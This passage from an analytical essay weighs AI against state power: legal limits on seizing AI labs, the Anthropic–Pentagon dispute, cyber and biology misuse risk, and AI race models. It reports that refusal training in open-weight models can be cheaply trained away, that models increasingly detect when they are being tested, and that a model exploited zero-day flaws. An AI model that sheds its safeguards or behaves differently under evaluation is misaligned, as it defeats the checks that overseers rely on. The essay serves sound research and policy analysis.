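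A US president probably can't nationalise a company without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress can authorise one, as it did in the 1916 law that Woodrow Wilson used to take over the railways in 1917. If the government nationalised an AI lab, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would then have the models and the computers, but the researchers could resign.

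Chinese law requires more of companies from the start. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist the state's intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges companies to cooperate when the police or security agencies ask for data. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the government to requisition civilian property. Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

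Lawyers disagree about how far the intelligence law reaches, and Chinese companies sometimes resist. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. But Chinese companies cannot expect a court to overrule a minister on national security. Open criticism can also be risky. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

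### Did Anthropic restrain the state?

Anthropic made it harder for officials to punish a company that refused them. Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, and it publicly described how officials had tried to justify them. Courts could not have done this without a company willing to sue. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and many companies would have given in rather than risk losing that much.

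Anthropic had the resolve and the money to fight, but it could hardly have held out for long without a court that had the power to stop the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm before Judge Lin suspended the measures.

Neither of them stopped the uses Anthropic objected to. No ruling forbids the Pentagon from using another company's model to build autonomous weapons or analyse Americans' data. Anthropic protected its right to refuse and much of its business, but the state kept the capability.

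Many people would be glad of that, because nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a more careful version of this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier on which military missions depend should not reserve control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Amodei. Another chief executive could use the same freedom to withhold AI from a government defending an ally, or to favour one political party over another.

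Anthropic also chose whom its limits would protect. It refused mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence. A parliament might have set different limits after hearing from people Anthropic did not have to consult.

But Anthropic had no practical veto. It could not block an operation or switch off a deployed model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A government that loses one of several suppliers can still do everything the law allows. The danger would be much greater if one company had a model that nobody else could match and the military could not manage without it. That company could restrain a government by refusing to supply it, but it could use the same advantage to dictate to the government.

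Congress could avoid relying on either kind of owner by writing the limits into law. A ban on mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and even if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The ban would also have a democratic mandate, which a company's terms of service lack. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal can delay the government and draw attention to its plans. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such refusals riskier. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their position.

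Ordinary citizens had little part in the dispute. Anthropic could refuse because it had something the Pentagon wanted to buy and could afford to sue in two courts at once. A person who pays $20 a month for Claude has neither advantage. Customers could not have enforced the surveillance ban that protected them, because they were not parties to the contract, and they could not have stopped Anthropic from giving it up.

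The dispute also did not test whether AI held by citizens can offset state power. Nobody used an open-weight model to resist the Pentagon, and no court considered whether the government could stop people from running one. Civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic by filing legal briefs, which does not depend on having AI.

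## Does wide access put dangerous capability in more hands?

The main objection to giving everyone powerful AI is that one person might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while checking a government takes a great many people. Each new holder adds a little to the check on the state but might also use the same AI to attack a power grid or start an epidemic. The objection requires only that a few people want to do such harm, that AI supplies skills they lack, and that everyone else's AI fails to stop them.

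### How small risks add up

Suppose *N* people hold a capable model. Each has a chance *p* of attempting serious harm, and each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding. The chance that a given holder does no serious harm is then 1 − *pq*. If the holders act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ᴺ

Suppose *N* is 100 million and *p* is 1 in 10 million, so that about ten people try. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent if *q* is 0.01, and 63 per cent if *q* is 0.1. The table adds a group of 10,000 holders and the world's population, with the same *p*.

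| Holders | Expected attempts | *q* = 0.001 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 830 | 56.4% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured *p* or *q* for a catastrophe. But they show that a very small chance of bad intent can still add up to a large risk when there are enough holders. If the number of holders doubles, defenders have to halve *q* to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same. Risk also accumulates over time, so 9.5 per cent a year becomes 63 per cent over ten years.

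Assuming that attackers succeed or fail independently can overstate the risk, because attackers who all need the same rare skill might all fail. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody can succeed and a 10 per cent chance that *q* is 0.1. The average *q* is still 0.01, but the risk with 100 million holders is 6.3 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

Keeping advanced AI in few hands can also be dangerous. A government with a monopoly on it could be far more likely than a random citizen to abuse its power, and far more likely to succeed. If it had a 5 per cent chance of trying to make its rule permanent and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it tried, the risk of permanent rule would be 4.5 per cent. Wide access may therefore reduce the risk of government abuse while increasing the risk of misuse by others.

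Wide access could also lower *q*, because AI holders include programmers who repair software and scientists who develop vaccines. If their work reduced *q* from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk with 100 million holders would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about whether wide access would help defenders this much.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The offence-defence balance is how easily a technology lets attackers do harm compared with how easily it lets defenders prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied how this balance changes when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, software flaws known to an attacker but not to the people who could fix them.

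Suppose a program has *V* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to be left with

*A* × (*V* − *D*) / *V*

usable flaws. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 on average, because the defender has probably found a different one. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5. But if each side finds nine, the attacker is back to 0.9, and when both find all ten it has none.

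Equal improvements on both sides therefore help the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. An attacker can rush through gaps in a thinly spread army until that army grows large enough to hold the whole front. In 1940 Germany exploited the gap along the Belgian border, where France had not extended its fortified Maginot Line.

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the model predicts a dangerous period before defenders gain the advantage. That period could be shorter if both sides use similar AI, because they would tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. It could be much longer if programmers keep adding new flaws or owners don't install the repairs, and the model leaves out both problems.

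*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose AI makes its attacks stronger and also learns to get around the defender's AI. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding when neither side uses AI. Under the paper's formula, the chance rises to 18 per cent if AI doubles the attacker's strength, and falls back to 10 per cent if the defender's strength doubles too. If the attacker's AI then cancels half of the defender's gain, the chance rises to 13 per cent.

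A defender with many systems may have to spread its effort so thinly that it hardly protects any of them. Bono shows that this disadvantage disappears if an attack on one system fully informs the defence of the others. That would require organisations to share what they learn, and he expects them to share too little because each can gain by being a harder target than its neighbour, even though this only diverts the attacker to the neighbour. This expectation rests on an economic argument, since his formal model doesn't cover competition among defenders.

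Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom shift the balance between attack and defence much. Part of his evidence is that death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, have killed nobody in war since 1945, even though no country has a reliable defence against them, partly because governments fear retaliation. A lone attacker who expected to die, or whom nobody could identify, would have less reason to fear it.

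David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, made a similar objection in August 2026 to Zuckerberg's essay on balancing power among AI users. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he recalls that people built careers on working out a stable nuclear strategy for two main players. No one has shown that a stable balance is possible among 8.3 billion holders of superintelligence. Even if it is, Wroe thinks the world might go through a period of cyberattacks and other disasters before reaching it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would suggest the same for hacking.

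### Hacking: the release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The company offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

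Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model, Mythos, sound formidable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) checked the company's claim against public evidence and separated two skills that people often confuse: finding a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend.

Mythos was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. However, the journalist Tom Quinn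 reports that AISI could not tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mythos may not explain the whole rise, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the tools he had used before.

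Mythos still helped defenders by raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws were serious, so engineers wasted less time. Writing exploits can also help defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. But attackers need exploits more than defenders do, so a model that improves most at writing them could help attackers more if everyone received it at once. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities were widely released, people would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

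This is a good reason to give defenders a head start. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example with ten flaws, if both sides find five, the attacker is left with 2.5 on average. If a head start lets the defenders find eight, that falls to one. But the head start is short. Open-weight models had been trailing closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so if that gap holds, anyone could download a model like Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

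### Hacking: the PHP flaws

Security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. They reported the flaws instead of exploiting them, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026).

Defenders found the flaws first, but they still had to get the fixes onto millions of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and a published fix shows attackers where to look. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes fears that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

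By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Some attackers may have broken in without being noticed, and five days is a short time to discover that.

The PHP case supports giving AI to people who look for flaws, but not necessarily to everyone. The researchers used commercial models, whose owners could have cut off their access. The case also shows that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model makes the defender's job too easy. In the model, finding a flaw is enough to fix it, but with PHP the dangerous period began after the flaw was found.

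### Biology: what models do for beginners

Biological attacks could be far more dangerous than hacking if AI gave many people the ability to attempt them, because they are harder to defend against. One reason to worry is that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

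Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to the internet, and gave a randomly chosen half of them the leading AI models as well. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus.

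In the trial, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent managed to keep cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

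AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which they could work on for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where the comparison was possible.

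These were mostly exam-like problems, and the participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, novices with AI did much better than those without it. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use AI well could gain more than these participants did.

The two studies are consistent if hands-on skill is the main obstacle, since a chatbot can't supply that skill. But a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. One task began with a design choice that could be made on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used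 a design that could work. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded in the laboratory.

That figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025, so it is weak evidence that today's models give beginners little help. They add, in a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, that if hands-on skill does prove an insurmountable barrier, people should worry more about insiders and about AI agents that order work from commercial laboratories.

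Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but each may have a much higher *q*. The review also cites evidence that current frontier models can give accurate guidance on recreating a known human virus.

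As a rough guide, about ten attempts with a *q* of 0.01 carry a 9.5 per cent risk without AI. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success by a factor of 1.4, as in the laboratory trial, the risk would rise to 13 per cent. If the factor were 4.16, as in the computer tasks, it would rise to 34 per cent. An attack is much harder than either study's tasks, so neither number is a forecast, but the difference shows how much the risk depends on whether future models can also help with the practical work.

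### Why open weights cannot exempt biology

Wroe points out that Zuckerberg does not rely on a balance of power to handle biological threats. In Wroe's view, a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for others, such as hacking. This goes a little too far, because it is consistent to trust the balance only where defenders can repair the damage quickly. But the exception is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because the same weights hold its knowledge of both biology and hacking.

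Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant facts. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its open-weight model Beam, published in November 2026, refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests while complying with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. But anyone who downloads a model can train it further until it stops refusing. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

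A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and found that the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. This safeguard is more durable but incomplete, because the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and a model that reasons well enough might work some of it out on its own.

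Safeguards on hosted models fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards. But the owner of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model when a problem appears, whereas a publisher cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Nobody knows on release day everything a model will be able to do, because people later find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools and train it on specialised data. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a comparison made at release therefore doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes that comparison even less reliable.

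### How much does one more release add?

Supporters of open models reply that critics often measure the wrong thing, since a model's dangerous advice may already be in textbooks or on the web. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do without it. To assess it, a researcher has to identify a particular threat, find out how dangerous it already is and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence of what the model adds and how hard that would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models.

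Suppose *q* in the formula is 0.005 for an attacker without the model and 0.01 for one with it. The chance of a catastrophe among 100 million holders is then 4.9 per cent without the release and 9.5 per cent with it, so the release adds 4.6 percentage points.

This is a fair correction, and the biology trials follow it by comparing people who have AI with people who have the internet. But a lack of evidence that a model adds danger doesn't show that it adds none, particularly when few people have run the necessary trials. By 2026 most evaluations still didn't compare open models systematically with existing alternatives, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

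Developers can also miss a growing danger if they compare each new model only with the best one already available, because every release may look nearly harmless. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise *q* by a tenth. The first would raise the risk from 9.5 per cent to 10.4, but after all ten it would be about 23 per cent. A developer could notice the cumulative increase by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed.

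### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks it is usually hopeless to try to contain a capability permanently, because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can get one. Governments and companies could track what the leading models can do and prepare for those abilities while few people have access to them.

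The buffer's usefulness depends on what defenders have to do in it. A few months may be enough to search important software for flaws, as Project Glasswing tried to do, but not to replace old hospital computers or build a new vaccine factory. Faster progress in AI would also give defenders more to do in the same time.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls d/acc. These include cleaner indoor air, faster outbreak detection and better vaccines to limit disease, and mathematical proofs that software does what it should. Such defences lower *q* without anyone having to identify attackers in advance, so they don't require a government to watch its citizens.

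Buterin's approach is the easiest to combine with a check on the state. Cleaning the air in a school also protects children from natural diseases, so it is worthwhile even if nobody ever attempts an attack. But it is hard to persuade people to pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to others. Although Buterin favours decentralisation, he did not want to rely entirely on defenders keeping up with attackers. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he also discussed building AI hardware so that governments could temporarily cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent in an emergency.

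### Releasing models in stages

A developer can deliberately create a buffer by giving a model to a few trusted users before releasing it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a "differential access program", and R Street's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* treats tiered access as a way to reconcile openness with security. With only 10,000 holders, the risk in the table is 0.01 per cent even if *q* is 0.1. Careful vetting should also reduce *p*.

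The calculation assumes that nobody steals the model and no rival publishes an equivalent. It also ignores what the chosen users might do. An intelligence agency with early access could use the model to break into other people's systems before their owners had repaired them. A large company could protect itself while the volunteers who maintain essential free software waited for access, and governments are unlikely to include dissidents among their trusted users.

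Staged access is therefore compatible with the levelling argument if the last stage reaches the public within months, because citizens then lose little. If officials can extend the earlier stages indefinitely, staged access gives them the monopoly that supporters of open models fear. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

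Wroe objects that critics of regulation present a false choice between giving everyone superintelligence and letting a government and one or two laboratories control it. He wants accountable, elected governments to regulate access for everyone, including themselves. This is sensible in a country with independent courts and fair elections, but it helps people less if their government is neither accountable nor elected. Even an elected government may be reluctant to limit its own access.

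### What if one person really could do it?

Defence may not always be possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows whether the urn contains one. In one of his hypothetical examples, nuclear weapons are easy to make from ordinary materials, much as in Alexander's story of the Model T bomb.

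Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that civilisation is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

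If a black ball gave individuals that power, the remedies would be drastic. Bostrom considers restricting the technology, changing people's motives, and policing so effective that it stops attacks before they happen. He illustrates such policing with a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for signs of danger and alerts human officers. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that such a system could strengthen a despotic government.

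Under this formula, if each of 8.3 billion people had a 1 in 10 million chance of trying and *q* was 0.1, the police would have to stop all but about one of the 830 expected attempts to keep the risk near 10 per cent. They would also need to avoid flagging innocent people, because a system that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag 8.3 million.

This remedy would remove the first benefit people want from privately held AI, which is being able to plan and organise out of the state's sight. It would also give officials the means to find their critics, because a government with good reason to watch everyone for weapons could use the same surveillance to look for dissent with little extra effort.

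Governments may be able to guard against biological attacks less intrusively, because an attacker needs physical materials as well as advice. Officials can require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. This affects few businesses and leaves everyone else's conversations alone. Hackers need little more than a computer and an internet connection, so governments have no equivalent place to stop them.

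## Why would rivals choose less safety than they want?

Many defences against misuse take time. A company that tests a model for months, or gives it to trusted users first, may see a rival reach the public before it does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Each of these men could slow his own company, but a company that slows alone may fall behind its rivals. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

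### Private speed, shared risk

A company that skips a month of testing gets the full benefit of the time saved, but the extra danger falls on everyone, including its rivals and people who have never used AI. The company therefore has little reason to consider more than its own share of that danger. When its rivals also cut testing, all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer, yet keep about the same relative positions, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes.

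### How far would they cut?

In the two-by-two game at the start, players could only test fully or rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety, so we can calculate how much safety they would give up.

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

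A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The size of *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

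Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

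The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives the Nash equilibrium

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

when *µ* is less than *en*. Otherwise every team takes full precautions and *s* is 1.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would have the same chance of winning, but its expected payoff would be 0.5.

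Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues show that it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Call this gap *∆*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *∆*, so it could expect at most *s* − *∆* from winning. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore deter it by choosing

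*s* = *∆*/*e*

again up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the risk of disaster when *µ* is 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. In the first column, going from two teams to five lowers each team's chance of winning from a half to a fifth. Each team then worries less about the danger of its own AI, because another team will probably build AI first, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, adding teams also narrows the gap between the two most capable, on average from one third to one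 sixth, so the leader can maintain less safety without losing its lead.

Halving enmity halves what a team gains by beating a rival. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, this is enough to make cutting safety pointless. But teams still cut safety if they know that they are weak or that a rival is close behind.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Two fierce rivals that know nothing about their capabilities both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that learns its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so every team chooses less than 0.5 except the strongest possible one, which has a capability of 1. A weak team will probably lose unless it cuts safety, and it suffers from its own cut only if it wins. A strong team can't take full precautions either, because its rival narrows the gap by cutting safety. On average, the winner has a capability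 of two thirds and therefore a safety level of one third.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which also averages one third. This is as dangerous as each team knowing only its own capability, but only because *e* and *µ* are both 1 here. When *e* is 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can take full precautions, which happens a quarter of the time. A team that knows only its own capability can never be sure it has such a lead, so it never chooses a safety level above 0.67. Making all the capabilities known therefore reduces the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

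This result is about knowing who is ahead. Teams in the model also choose their safety level once and keep it, whereas a real laboratory could stop if it discovered that its next system was dangerous, so learning more about the danger might well make the laboratory safer.

### How much comes from the prize?

If *e* is 0, every team in the model takes full precautions, however many teams there are. Sharing the risk makes teams careless only if they also have a reason to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the two causes using an example with three identical laboratories that are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

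A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy all three businesses, but a laboratory deciding whether to hurry counts only the loss of its own business, a third of the total. Arriving earlier also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but only by lowering its rivals' odds. Both causes lead laboratories to choose less safety than they want, and the table shows what happens when either is removed.

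| What makes the laboratories hurry | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize and the uncounted losses | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | about 37 months | 33% |
| The uncounted losses only | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, because one rule sets everyone's pace | 69 months | 6% |

The two causes strengthen each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage effectively gives the prize three times as much weight. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The numbers show how the causes could combine, but they don't measure how much each one influences real companies.

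### Racing while expecting to lose

Nobody in Armstrong's model expects to end up worse off than if AI had never been built, because a disaster counts as zero. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, lets it be much worse than that. Two countries could each deploy AGI, and whichever goes first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and the leader gets its whole value, *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country *D*, including the one that waited. Their expected payoffs are:

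- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The shared ruin is the same in both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *πV* is more than *I*. But the leader expects to gain overall only if *πV* is more than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. In between is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where countries race although they expect to lose by it:

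*I*/*π* < *V* < (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Suppose *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The region then runs from *V* = 20 to *V* = 120. If *V* is 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so each country wants to go first. If *D* is 1,000 instead, the leader expects −480 and the follower −500. Going first is still better by 20, and the region now extends to 1,020. In this model, a worse disaster doesn't deter either country from racing, and it widens the range of prizes for which racing brings an expected loss.

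The result depends on a disaster harming both countries. If it hurt only the country that caused it, the follower in the first example would expect 0 rather than −50, and both countries would rather wait. Armstrong's model similarly gives all firms nothing after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. This assumption fits a loss of control over superintelligence better than an accident that bankrupts one company.

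Each country's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. If neither deployed, both would get 0, so a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. The suicide region is therefore a Stag Hunt in which trust has already broken down. Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his model with RAND's, saying that he assumes the race is under way and the rival will accelerate. He explains why countries in that position would keep racing, but not why they must end up in it.

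Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion because, in their model, a country that pauses can still win and would then build a safe AI. They assume that an AI built by a racing country has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Their formulas imply that if one of two equally capable countries pauses while the other races, the risk of disaster falls from 15 to about 12 per cent. This result assumes that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

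Whether restraint is worth the weaker chance of winning depends on how much harm a disaster would do. Roussel and colleagues compare that harm with the value of a safe win. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best to copy the other. Above 8.9 times, a country does best to pause even if its rival races. The prospect of a worse disaster can therefore give a country reason to hold back, but only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely.

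### One winner, one race and correct beliefs

These models mostly give the prize to one winner, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that leaks or a close finish could spread it. Sharing the prize reduces the pressure considerably. In the suicide-region example with *V* at 60, a country would no longer want to go first if the follower received more than a third of the prize. In Gan's example, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

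Armstrong's teams and Tan's countries also get only one race, while real companies can change speed and watch their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose safety can advance half as fast as the firms can, and their profits grow 5 per cent a year when both race. Keeping pace with safety would give them 2.5 per cent growth without the danger, so racing leaves both worse off if the risk of disaster exceeds about 2.5 per cent a year.

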